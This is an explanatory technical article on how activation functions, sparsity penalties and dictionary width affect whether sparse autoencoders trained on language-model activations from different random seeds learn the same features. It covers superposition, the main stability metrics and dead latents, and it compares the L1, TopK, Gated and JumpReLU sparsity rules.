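# How activation functions, sparsity penalties and dictionary width affect the stability of sparse autoencoder features

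## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why might two training runs disagree?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger neural network into a long list of directions, only a few of which are active on any given input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behavior from its internal parts, apply SAEs to language models because the directions are often easier to describe in words than the model's neurons. One direction may be active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and another when it contains errors in computer code.

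Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights often learn different directions. How much they differ depends on the rule that keeps most directions inactive, the number of directions, and how many can be active at once.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

A language model cuts text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer of the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Most neurons don't stand for just one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

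The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input that are useful to it) than it has neurons. It gives each feature its own direction in activation space and lets the directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this in a tiny network trained to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network represented only the two most important, giving each its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

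Neighbouring points of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout aimed at one feature also picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's strength. This interference does little harm if the neighbours are rarely present together. Real models also have far more room, because they use spaces with many dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Polysemantic neurons are then unsurprising, because the architecture sets the neuron axes while training sets the feature directions, and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the two need not line up.

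A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that methods of the SAE family can recover interpretable features even where superposition is absent. Finding readable directions with an SAE is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model has an underlying list of features, and whether such a list exists bears directly on whether two runs should agree.

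### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

Suppose that features are directions and that few are present at once. Each activation vector is then a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Sparse dictionary learning is the task of recovering that list from the vectors alone. Even when the list is known, finding exactly the best few weights for one vector is NP-hard. An SAE approximates the solution with little enough compute to scale to billions of training vectors.

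For an activation vector **x** of *d* numbers and an SAE with *F* units, the two halves of the network, encoder and decoder, are

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns **x** into *F* coefficients **z**, and the activation function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed vector, then adds the results and a constant offset to produce the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Each of the *F* units is called a latent and consists of a row of the encoder matrix, the matching column of the decoder matrix, and its coefficient on each input. The decoder columns are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary.

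Many papers call the latent itself a feature, which makes it easy to confuse what the SAE learned with what the language model represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) is the central reference on disagreement between runs. Its conference version (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses "latent" for a part of the SAE and "feature" for the concept that the latent may represent.

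Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z}),$$

averaged over a great many activation vectors. The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. *S* is a sparsity penalty and λ sets its weight. In the older design, ReLU+L1, σ replaces negative numbers with zero and *S* is the sum of the coefficients; in a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the *k* largest coefficients and the penalty is unnecessary. Nothing in the loss refers to what the language model does with a direction, or to what any other SAE has learned.

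A small example makes the terms concrete. Take activation vectors of two numbers and an SAE with four latents, whose atoms are

- **a**₁ = (1, 0)
- **a**₂ = (0.6, 0.8)
- **a**₃ = (0, 1)
- **a**₄ = (−0.8, 0.6)

with no offset. The input is **x** = (2.2, 1.6), and the encoder returns the coefficients (1, 2, 0, 0). The decoder computes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), and the vector is back exactly, from two atoms out of four. Had the encoder returned 1.9 for the second coefficient, the result would have been (2.14, 1.52) and the reconstruction loss 0.01.

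All four atoms have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty by stretching atoms and shrinking their coefficients, without making anything sparser. For example, if **a**₂ were stretched to (1.2, 1.6) and its coefficient halved from 2 to 1, the reconstruction would be unchanged, but the sum of the coefficients would drop from 3 to 2. Stretching it further would lower the sum further. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, therefore hold every atom at unit length, and this unit-norm constraint became standard. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent the same problem by multiplying each coefficient by its atom's length inside the penalty.

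Three numbers describe most SAEs in the literature. Dictionary width is the number of latents, *F*. Dividing it by *d* gives the expansion factor, which is 2 in the example; Bricken and colleagues went from 1 to 256 on a layer of 512 neurons, so up to 131,072 latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

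$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation vector. An SAE that always returned the mean would score zero. Some papers report the complement instead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, give the error as a fraction of what always predicting the mean would produce.

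Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Roughly 65% of the latents in the widest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired over ten million tokens, so nominal width can greatly overstate how many latents are in use.

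### What a seed changes

An SAE's starting weights come from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that fixes what the generator produces. Changing the seed starts training from a different point. Paulo and Belrose kept everything else the same, including the order of the training data, so any difference between their runs comes from the initial weights. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also determines which data samples are used for training and evaluation, so "stable across seeds" is a somewhat different claim there.

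Using the same seed for different SAEs can also mislead researchers. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Its makers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed contributed to an earlier success in matching latents between adjacent layers of those models.

Some differences between runs are meaningless because the latents of an SAE have no inherent order. Shuffling the encoder rows, encoder biases and decoder columns in the same way doesn't change the function the SAE computes, a property called permutation symmetry. The four-latent example has 24 such equivalent versions, each with different-looking weight matrices. Latent 17 in one run therefore has no particular relation to latent 17 in the next, and comparing the runs requires pairing up their latents first.

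In a ReLU SAE, multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by a positive number and dividing its atom by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. The unit-norm constraint on atoms removes this freedom of scale.

Two training runs can differ in more than the order and scale of their atoms because an SAE's loss is non-convex. If a loss is convex, the average of two lowest points is also a lowest point. Permutation symmetry alone shows that this fails for SAEs. Suppose a good SAE has atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second SAE has the same atoms in swapped order. Averaging the two dictionaries gives two copies of (0.5, 0.5), which cover only one direction and reconstruct most inputs poorly. The loss is therefore higher between the two solutions than at either of them. The loss has many local minima, and because gradient descent only moves downhill, it generally settles in one near its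 starting point.

Some low points of the loss differ only in the order of their atoms, which is harmless, but others have atoms that point in different directions. The vector (2.2, 1.6) from the example can also be written exactly as 2.2 × **a**₁ + 1.6 × **a**₃, with the same number of atoms. Only the pattern over many inputs can settle which decomposition is better, and where that pattern is weak, two runs may reasonably settle on different ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement is of this kind, with different seeds picking different axes for the same region of activation space.

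Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to non-convexity, which creates many local optima. In the 2026 version, they add that TopK may make the problem worse because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can change which latents are selected. This explanation is incomplete because non-convexity accounts for why runs can disagree but doesn't predict how much. They partly concede this, noting that one might have expected different optima to have more in common than they found.

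### When two dictionaries count as the same

Two dictionaries are equivalent if they contain the same directions, up to order and scale. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, write this as a condition on dictionaries *A* and *A*′: there must be a one-to-one pairing π of their atoms, and non-zero numbers λᵢ, such that

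$$\mathbf{a}_i = \lambda_i\, \mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

By this test, {(1, 0), (0.6, 0.8)} and {(1.2, 1.6), (3, 0)} are the same dictionary. The dictionary {(1, 0), (0, 1)} is different, although its atoms span the same plane. Because λᵢ may be negative, the definition treats an atom and its opposite as one direction, even though they push the reconstruction opposite ways in an SAE with non-negative coefficients.

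No two real runs meet the condition exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. They use the fraction of latents that have a near match in the other run (the shared fraction) or the average similarity of matched atoms (PW-MCC).

### Why the difference matters in practice

To label a latent, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it fires and writes an explanation of it. If the next SAE has different latents, this labelling has to be redone from scratch, as Song and colleagues point out. Researchers also explain a model's behaviour with circuits, which trace how latents drive one another. A circuit described using one SAE's latents may have no equivalent in another's.

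Templeton and colleagues steered Claude's outputs by raising or lowering chosen SAE latents. A direction that steers a model will still do so even if a second SAE doesn't find it, but we would then lose the grounds for calling it a unit of the model's own computation. Methods that use latents to remove knowledge or bias from a model also assume that the latents are such units.

A single run can also miss features. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with an explanation that predicted its firing well. The latent matched to it in a second run pointed in a nearly unrelated direction (cosine similarity 0.10) and fired on odd characters inside words, often in languages other than English. Someone who trained only the second SAE would have no sign that the legal-citation latent was missing. This is a serious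 problem for the more ambitious hope of using SAEs to list every feature in a model, for example to check that it will never lie. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested, only 30% of latents had a close counterpart in the other run.

Researchers disagree about whether the choice of sparsity rule can fix this. Early in 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU+L1 SAEs do, even at the same level of sparsity. Later that year, Song and colleagues reported nearly the reverse. TopK was among the most stable designs they tried, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched atoms on language-model activations.

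## How is feature stability measured?

Most measures of feature stability start from the cosine similarity of two atoms, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For atoms of length one, this is their dot product. The measures differ in how they pair the atoms of two runs and in how they combine thousands of similarities into one number. Both choices affect the result, but the second affects it much more.

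### Pairing the atoms

The simplest method pairs each atom in run *A* with whichever atom in run *B* is closest to it. Averaging over all *F* atoms gives the mean maximum cosine similarity:

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max_{j}\,\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j).$$

This score's weakness is that several atoms can have the same partner. Suppose run *A* learned (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and run *B* learned (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both of *A*'s atoms are closest to *B*'s (1, 0), with similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9 even though neither is matched with *B*'s (0, 1). From *B* to *A*, the similarities are 1 and 0.6, so the score is 0.8.

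Hungarian matching avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs the two copies of (1, 0) with each other and (0.8, 0.6) with (0, 1), for an average of 0.8 in either direction. An atom doesn't always get its nearest neighbour. If *A*'s first atom has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to *B*'s two atoms, and *A*'s second has 0.8 and 0.1, then pairing the closest two first gives a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm picks the other pairing, which gives 1.6.

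The algorithm is slow for large SAEs because its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported that matching two SAEs with 131,000 latents took 8 hours and used more than 300 GB of memory.

In practice, nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same similarity under both, and that the share of latents counted as common to two runs hardly changed. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest neighbours because this takes less computation. When they repeated the analysis with Hungarian matching, the latents matched by both methods made up 97.8% of those matched by either. The pairing method is therefore unlikely to explain large disagreements between papers, at least where dictionaries contain few near-duplicate atoms.

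### The two-run experiment on Pythia

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and learned to reconstruct the output of the model's sixth MLP, the feedforward part of a layer. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, taken from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia.

They then ran Hungarian matching twice, once on the decoder atoms and once on the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and its cosine similarity to that partner was at least 0.7 in both. By this definition, 42% of the latents were shared.

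The similarities had two peaks, one high and one low. Paulo and Belrose found an average similarity of 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner, and 0.33 where they disagreed. The two peaks are a good reason to count matches, because if there were a single peak around 0.7, the shared fraction would depend mostly on the choice of cutoff.

Using the encoder as well as the decoder makes the test stricter. In these SAEs the decoder starts as a copy of the encoder, but the two can diverge during training, so latents with similar decoder atoms can have different encoder rows and fire on different inputs. A test on decoders alone would pass every latent that passes the test on both, and possibly more, so the 42% figure is conservative and isn't directly comparable with decoder-only results.

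The figure is also uncertain. EleutherAI's earlier blog post gives 53% for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same layer, width, number of tokens and cutoff, and the paper doesn't explain the change. I would not conclude much from a ten-point difference between two papers' shared fractions unless they used the same code and settings.

### How often does one latent come back?

A shared fraction of 42% could mean that 42% of latents appear in every run and the rest never recur, or that every latent has a 42% chance of appearing in any given run. More runs can distinguish these cases, and Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for nine in all. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance, only about 1% of a run's latents would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The actual share was about 35%, so latents differ greatly in how often they recur across runs.

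Gerasimov and colleagues measure this for each latent separately. They choose one run as the anchor, train *N* others, and count how many contain an atom close to the anchor latent's atom **a**ᵢ:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}^{(k)}_j\big) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The term in braces contributes 1 if run *k* has a match and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the latent's reappearance probability, the chance that a new run would contain a close counterpart. The paper calls a latent stable if the estimate is 0.95 or more and unstable if it is 0.05 or less.

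Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each anchor latent could reappear in any of the 95 other runs. It counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 91 of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 4. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% fell between the two cutoffs. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, which equals the shared fraction from decoder-only, nearest-neighbour matching, averaged over the 95 comparisons. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, layer, width and matching rule all differ.

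Few labs will train 96 SAEs to evaluate one design. With three runs, a latent from one run can reappear in at most two others, so its stability estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Estimating the average stability of thousands of latents takes far fewer runs than estimating the stability of each one.

### Why an average and a count can disagree

The most common average is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their position paper, define it for two dictionaries of equal width as

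$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|\langle \mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. Hungarian matching finds the best π. Like their definition of equivalent dictionaries, the score ignores the scale and sign of atoms. With more than two runs, they average over all pairs of runs, and they report that two or three runs are enough for a steady estimate. Replacing *A*′ with the true features of a synthetic data set turns the score into GT-MCC, which measures correctness instead of repeatability.

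PW-MCC gives partial credit for a mediocre match, while a shared fraction gives all or nothing. Take ten matched pairs, six with a cosine similarity of 0.95 and four with 0.55, and compare them with ten pairs that all sit at 0.72:

| Similarities of the ten pairs | Average | Shared fraction at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.95, four at 0.55 | 0.79 | 60% |
| Ten at 0.72 | 0.72 | 100% |

The first dictionary has the higher average, but the second has the higher shared fraction. An average of 0.80 in one paper therefore doesn't by itself contradict a shared fraction of 42% in another. Here, though, the choice of score probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The average similarity in the Pythia experiment must lie between 0.33 and 0.72, which is still below 0.80, although it includes encoder similarity and so isn't quite a PW-MCC.

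Both scores assume that atoms pointing in similar directions represent similar things. Song and colleagues tested this by having a language model explain each latent in a matched pair and then rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.11, 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for those above 0.58. This supports using cosine similarity as a rough guide to shared meaning. However, each average covers only 20 sampled pairs, and the top group includes everything from 0.58 to 1, so the test doesn't show whether 0.7 is the right cutoff.

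### The cutoff

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. EleutherAI chose this cutoff because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Even without a cutoff, when the two matchings only had to give the same partner, more than 30% of latents had no counterpart in an SAE with 131,000 latents.

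Such a loose cutoff can give inconsistent matches when there are more than two runs. An atom in run 1 can match one in run 2, which matches one in run 3, even though the atoms in runs 1 and 3 are perpendicular. Which features count as shared by all three runs then depends on which run the others are matched against.

Raising the cutoff must lower the shared fraction or leave it unchanged. When comparing designs, it matters more whether their order changes. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cutoff for several kinds of SAE. The stable fraction fell and the unstable fraction rose for all of them, but their order stayed the same. This supports their comparison, but the result may not hold for other models or training settings, since the table above shows how easily an order can flip.

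### Similarity by chance

Two random directions in *d* dimensions have a cosine similarity of zero, give or take about 1/√*d*, which is about 0.04 for the 768-dimensional activation vectors of Pythia-160M. But a matching algorithm compares each latent with many candidates, and the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.15, so the Supreme Court latent's match at 0.10 was no better than chance.

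Chance similarity is much higher in low dimensions. One of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests uses 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, where the closest of 16 random directions to a given atom typically has an absolute cosine similarity of nearly 0.7. A score that would be impressive for a language model can therefore be close to chance in a toy setting. Real atoms also aren't spread evenly over all directions, which can raise the chance level further.

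A stability score is easier to interpret alongside the score random dictionaries would get on the same measure. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports this baseline and finds that, when training is short, decoder similarity can stay within 1.5% of the random level even though the reconstruction loss appears to have settled. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a second run would find the same atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues use a different control, SAEs trained on a language model with random weights.

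### Dead latents

A dead latent never fires, but, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out, it still has a decoder direction. Any measure computed only from decoders will count it. Suppose two SAEs have 1,000 latents each, of which 200 are dead, and the 800 live ones match perfectly. If the dead ones match at a chance level of 0.15, PW-MCC is 0.83 and the shared fraction is 80%, compared with 1 and 100% for the live latents alone.

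Leaving out dead latents fixes this, but an SAE with only 50 live latents could then score 100%, so a stability score should be reported with the number of live latents. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) reports the fraction of atoms that are neither dead nor duplicates of another atom.

Latents that fire very rarely have a similar effect. In Song and colleagues' runs, the ReLU+L1 SAE had many such latents, and their poor matches lowered its average. Training recipes also differ in how they treat these latents. Gerasimov and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that trains latents to reconstruct the remaining error once they have not fired for more than 20 batches, while Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs have no such loss. A comparison of sparsity rules can therefore partly reflect how well each recipe keeps latents active.

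### Do matched latents fire on the same inputs?

A latent's label comes from the texts on which it fires, so similar decoder directions aren't enough to justify reusing the label in another run. A direct test is to run both SAEs on the same inputs and correlate the coefficients of matched latents. Choi and colleagues report this correlation alongside decoder similarity and call it MCC (mean coefficient correlation). Song and colleagues also use the abbreviation MCC, but for a score that compares directions.

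The level of agreement can differ between feature directions and activations. In one of Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, a ReLU SAE's atoms had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true directions, but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility* finds that longer training improves agreement between decoders before it improves agreement between activations.

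A further test is whether matched latents affect the model in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares how editing matched latents changes the model's output, and recommends reporting both how many pairs pass this test and how many have high decoder similarity. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. For steering a model or removing a behaviour, this test is more relevant than decoder similarity.

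### What has to stay the same

A difference between two runs only measures dependence on the starting weights if everything else is equal:

- the language model, and the layer that supplies the activations
- the training text, the number of tokens and their order
- the SAE's design, width and sparsity setting, and the other training settings
- any rescaling of the activations before training or matching.

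Data order is easy to overlook because one seed often controls both the starting weights and the shuffling. Gerasimov and colleagues draw activations at random from a large store but use the same sampling seed in every run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also fixes the data-order seed in its tests of crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that reconstruct several sets of activations together. It uses three seeds for the starting weights, matches only latents that fire on test data, and requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 without taking absolute values. It then averages over all six directed pairs of runs.

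That protocol also measures similarity in the original units of the activations, which can greatly change the score. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. If the first coordinate was divided by ten for training, converting the atoms back to the original units gives (10, 0) and (6, 0.8), which have a similarity of 0.99.

Holding the data order fixed probably understates how much the features found by two independent labs would differ, because the labs would be unlikely to use the same order, or even the same text. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes in the training data or the underlying model.

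The Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed, so comparing them can't show how much the seed matters. The shared initialization could also inflate matches. For example, if training barely moved the dead latents, they could match almost perfectly between SAEs of the same shape. Matching results from Gemma Scope therefore need to be repeated on SAEs with different seeds before they count as evidence about the language model.

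Stability across seeds is also different from feature sensitivity, which *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that an active latent in one trained SAE stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. A latent could reappear in every run without staying active under paraphrase, and vice versa.

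## How do L1 penalties and TopK choose which latents fire?

The encoder computes a pre-activation for each latent, then applies the activation function. In a ReLU+L1 SAE, a latent fires when its pre-activation is positive, and the L1 penalty pushes pre-activations down during training. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires when its pre-activation is among the *k* largest. The L1 penalty also increases with the size of the activations, whereas TopK limits only how many are nonzero. This difference affects which dictionaries have the lowest loss, and therefore how much the starting weights can influence the learned dictionary.

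### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

With atoms of length one, the loss of a ReLU+L1 SAE is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0.$$

Penalizing the number of active latents would be closer to what researchers want, but that number doesn't change when a coefficient changes slightly, so gradient descent can't use it. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by λ. Its gradient for each active latent is λ, whether the coefficient is 0.1 or 100.

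Suppose an input consists of one feature with strength *c*, and one latent's atom points exactly along it. If the latent's coefficient is *z*, the loss is (*c* − *z*)² + λ*z*. The derivative, −2(*c* − *z*) + λ, is zero at

$$z = c - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or the best coefficient is zero if *c* is below λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the case where *c* and λ are both 1. The best coefficient is then 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The correct coefficient of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly but has a loss of 1.

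This lowering of coefficients, called shrinkage, subtracts the same amount from every coefficient, so weak features lose proportionally more. With λ = 1, a strength of 10 becomes 9.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero. When several latents are active, the same calculation applies to whatever the others leave unexplained, so activating one more latent lowers the loss only if its atom's dot product with that remainder exceeds λ/2.

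To check for shrinkage in trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues kept the encoder's choice of active latents and searched for the non-negative coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. The coefficients tended to rise in ReLU+L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on activations from a toy model and found that coefficients rose 22.5% with L1 and fell 0.05% with TopK.

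In Gao and colleagues' test, better coefficients closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two designs. The Gated SAE paper suggests this is because the penalty can also lead training to worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling the coefficients afterwards doesn't fix. For stability, this effect on directions matters more than shrinkage, because decoder-based scores such as PW-MCC ignore the size of the coefficients. But the penalty can also favour better atoms, because an atom that points more directly at the data needs a smaller coefficient.

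### The TopK rule

Makhzani and Frey proposed the TopK rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models. *k* sets L0 directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty and there is no λ to tune. One drawback, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that every token gets exactly *k* latents, however simple or complicated it is.

For a latent that TopK keeps, the gradient with respect to its coefficient is

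$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\,\mathbf{a}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}),$$

and this gradient adjusts the latent's encoder row. Its atom also receives a gradient, proportional to *z*ᵢ. A latent outside the top *k* has a coefficient of zero, and small changes to its weights leave it at zero, so neither its encoder row nor its atom learns anything from that input.

The four-latent SAE from earlier illustrates this. Its atoms are **a**₁ = (1, 0), **a**₂ = (0.6, 0.8), **a**₃ = (0, 1) and **a**₄ = (−0.8, 0.6). If each encoder row starts as a copy of its atom and *k* is 2, the input (2.2, 1.6) gives pre-activations of 2.2, 2.6, 1.6 and −0.8. TopK keeps the first two, and the decoder returns (3.76, 2.08), which is longer than the input, so the gradient lowers both coefficients. The third latent gets no gradient, even though 2.2 × **a**₁ + 1.6 × **a**₃ would reconstruct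 the input exactly. In a ReLU SAE with the same weights, the first three latents would all fire and learn.

Training may later lower the first latent's pre-activation below the third's, and the third then starts to learn from this input. Still, the seed determines the initial order of the pre-activations, and that order influences which latents learn from which inputs.

### Dead latents and the loss that revives them

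A TopK latent is dead if its pre-activation is never among the *k* largest, and a ReLU latent is dead if its pre-activation is never positive. The reconstruction loss gives neither kind of dead latent a gradient. A dead TopK latent can start firing again if the pre-activations of other latents fall, but a dead ReLU latent can't do so this way. Before the ReLU latent died, the L1 penalty also pushed its coefficient down every time it fired.

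Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died. They used two remedies. One was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. The other was an auxiliary loss for latents that hadn't fired for 10 million tokens. On each input, this loss takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and trains them to reconstruct the error that the active latents left:

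$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e} - W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{dead}}\|_2^2, \qquad \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{\text{dead}}$ contains the coefficients of the chosen dead latents, and α is typically 1/32. The extra loss increased computation by about 10%. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

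An older remedy, resampling, gives dead latents new starting weights several times during training. Gao and colleagues used it for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2, and those baselines had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. Neither rule, then, has to produce a high death rate.

Both remedies could affect stability. Resampling can add randomness partway through a run. The auxiliary loss trains a run's dead latents on the error left by its live ones, so if the live latents in two runs have already diverged, the revived latents may diverge too. But if both runs miss the same features, the auxiliary loss could help both find them.

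### Where other designs apply the pressure

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the *Bk* largest pre-activations across *B* inputs. Suppose *k* is 2 and the batch contains two inputs, with pre-activations of (5, 4, 3) and (2, 0.5, 0.4). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act here as a penalty for using another latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that after training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that an input's coefficients don't depend on the other inputs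 in the batch.

The Gated SAE separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its coefficient. Each latent has a gate, which is either on or off, and a magnitude path, which supplies the coefficient when the gate is on. The two paths share the same encoder direction but have their own scale and bias. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\|_2^2,$$

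where πᵢ is the gate's pre-activation. The last term asks the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder, so the gate learns to open for latents that help. The sparsity pressure acts on the gate and, through it, on the shared encoder directions. It doesn't reach the scale and bias that only the magnitude path uses, so the SAE can correct for shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU+L1 SAEs for comparable reconstruction.

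JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. It sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its coefficient. For a single feature of strength *c*, leaving the latent off adds *c*² to the reconstruction loss and turning it on adds a penalty of λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 keeps its coefficient of 2, whereas L1 with the same λ would reduce it to 1.5. A feature of strength 0.8 gets a coefficient of zero, whereas L1 would give it 0.3.

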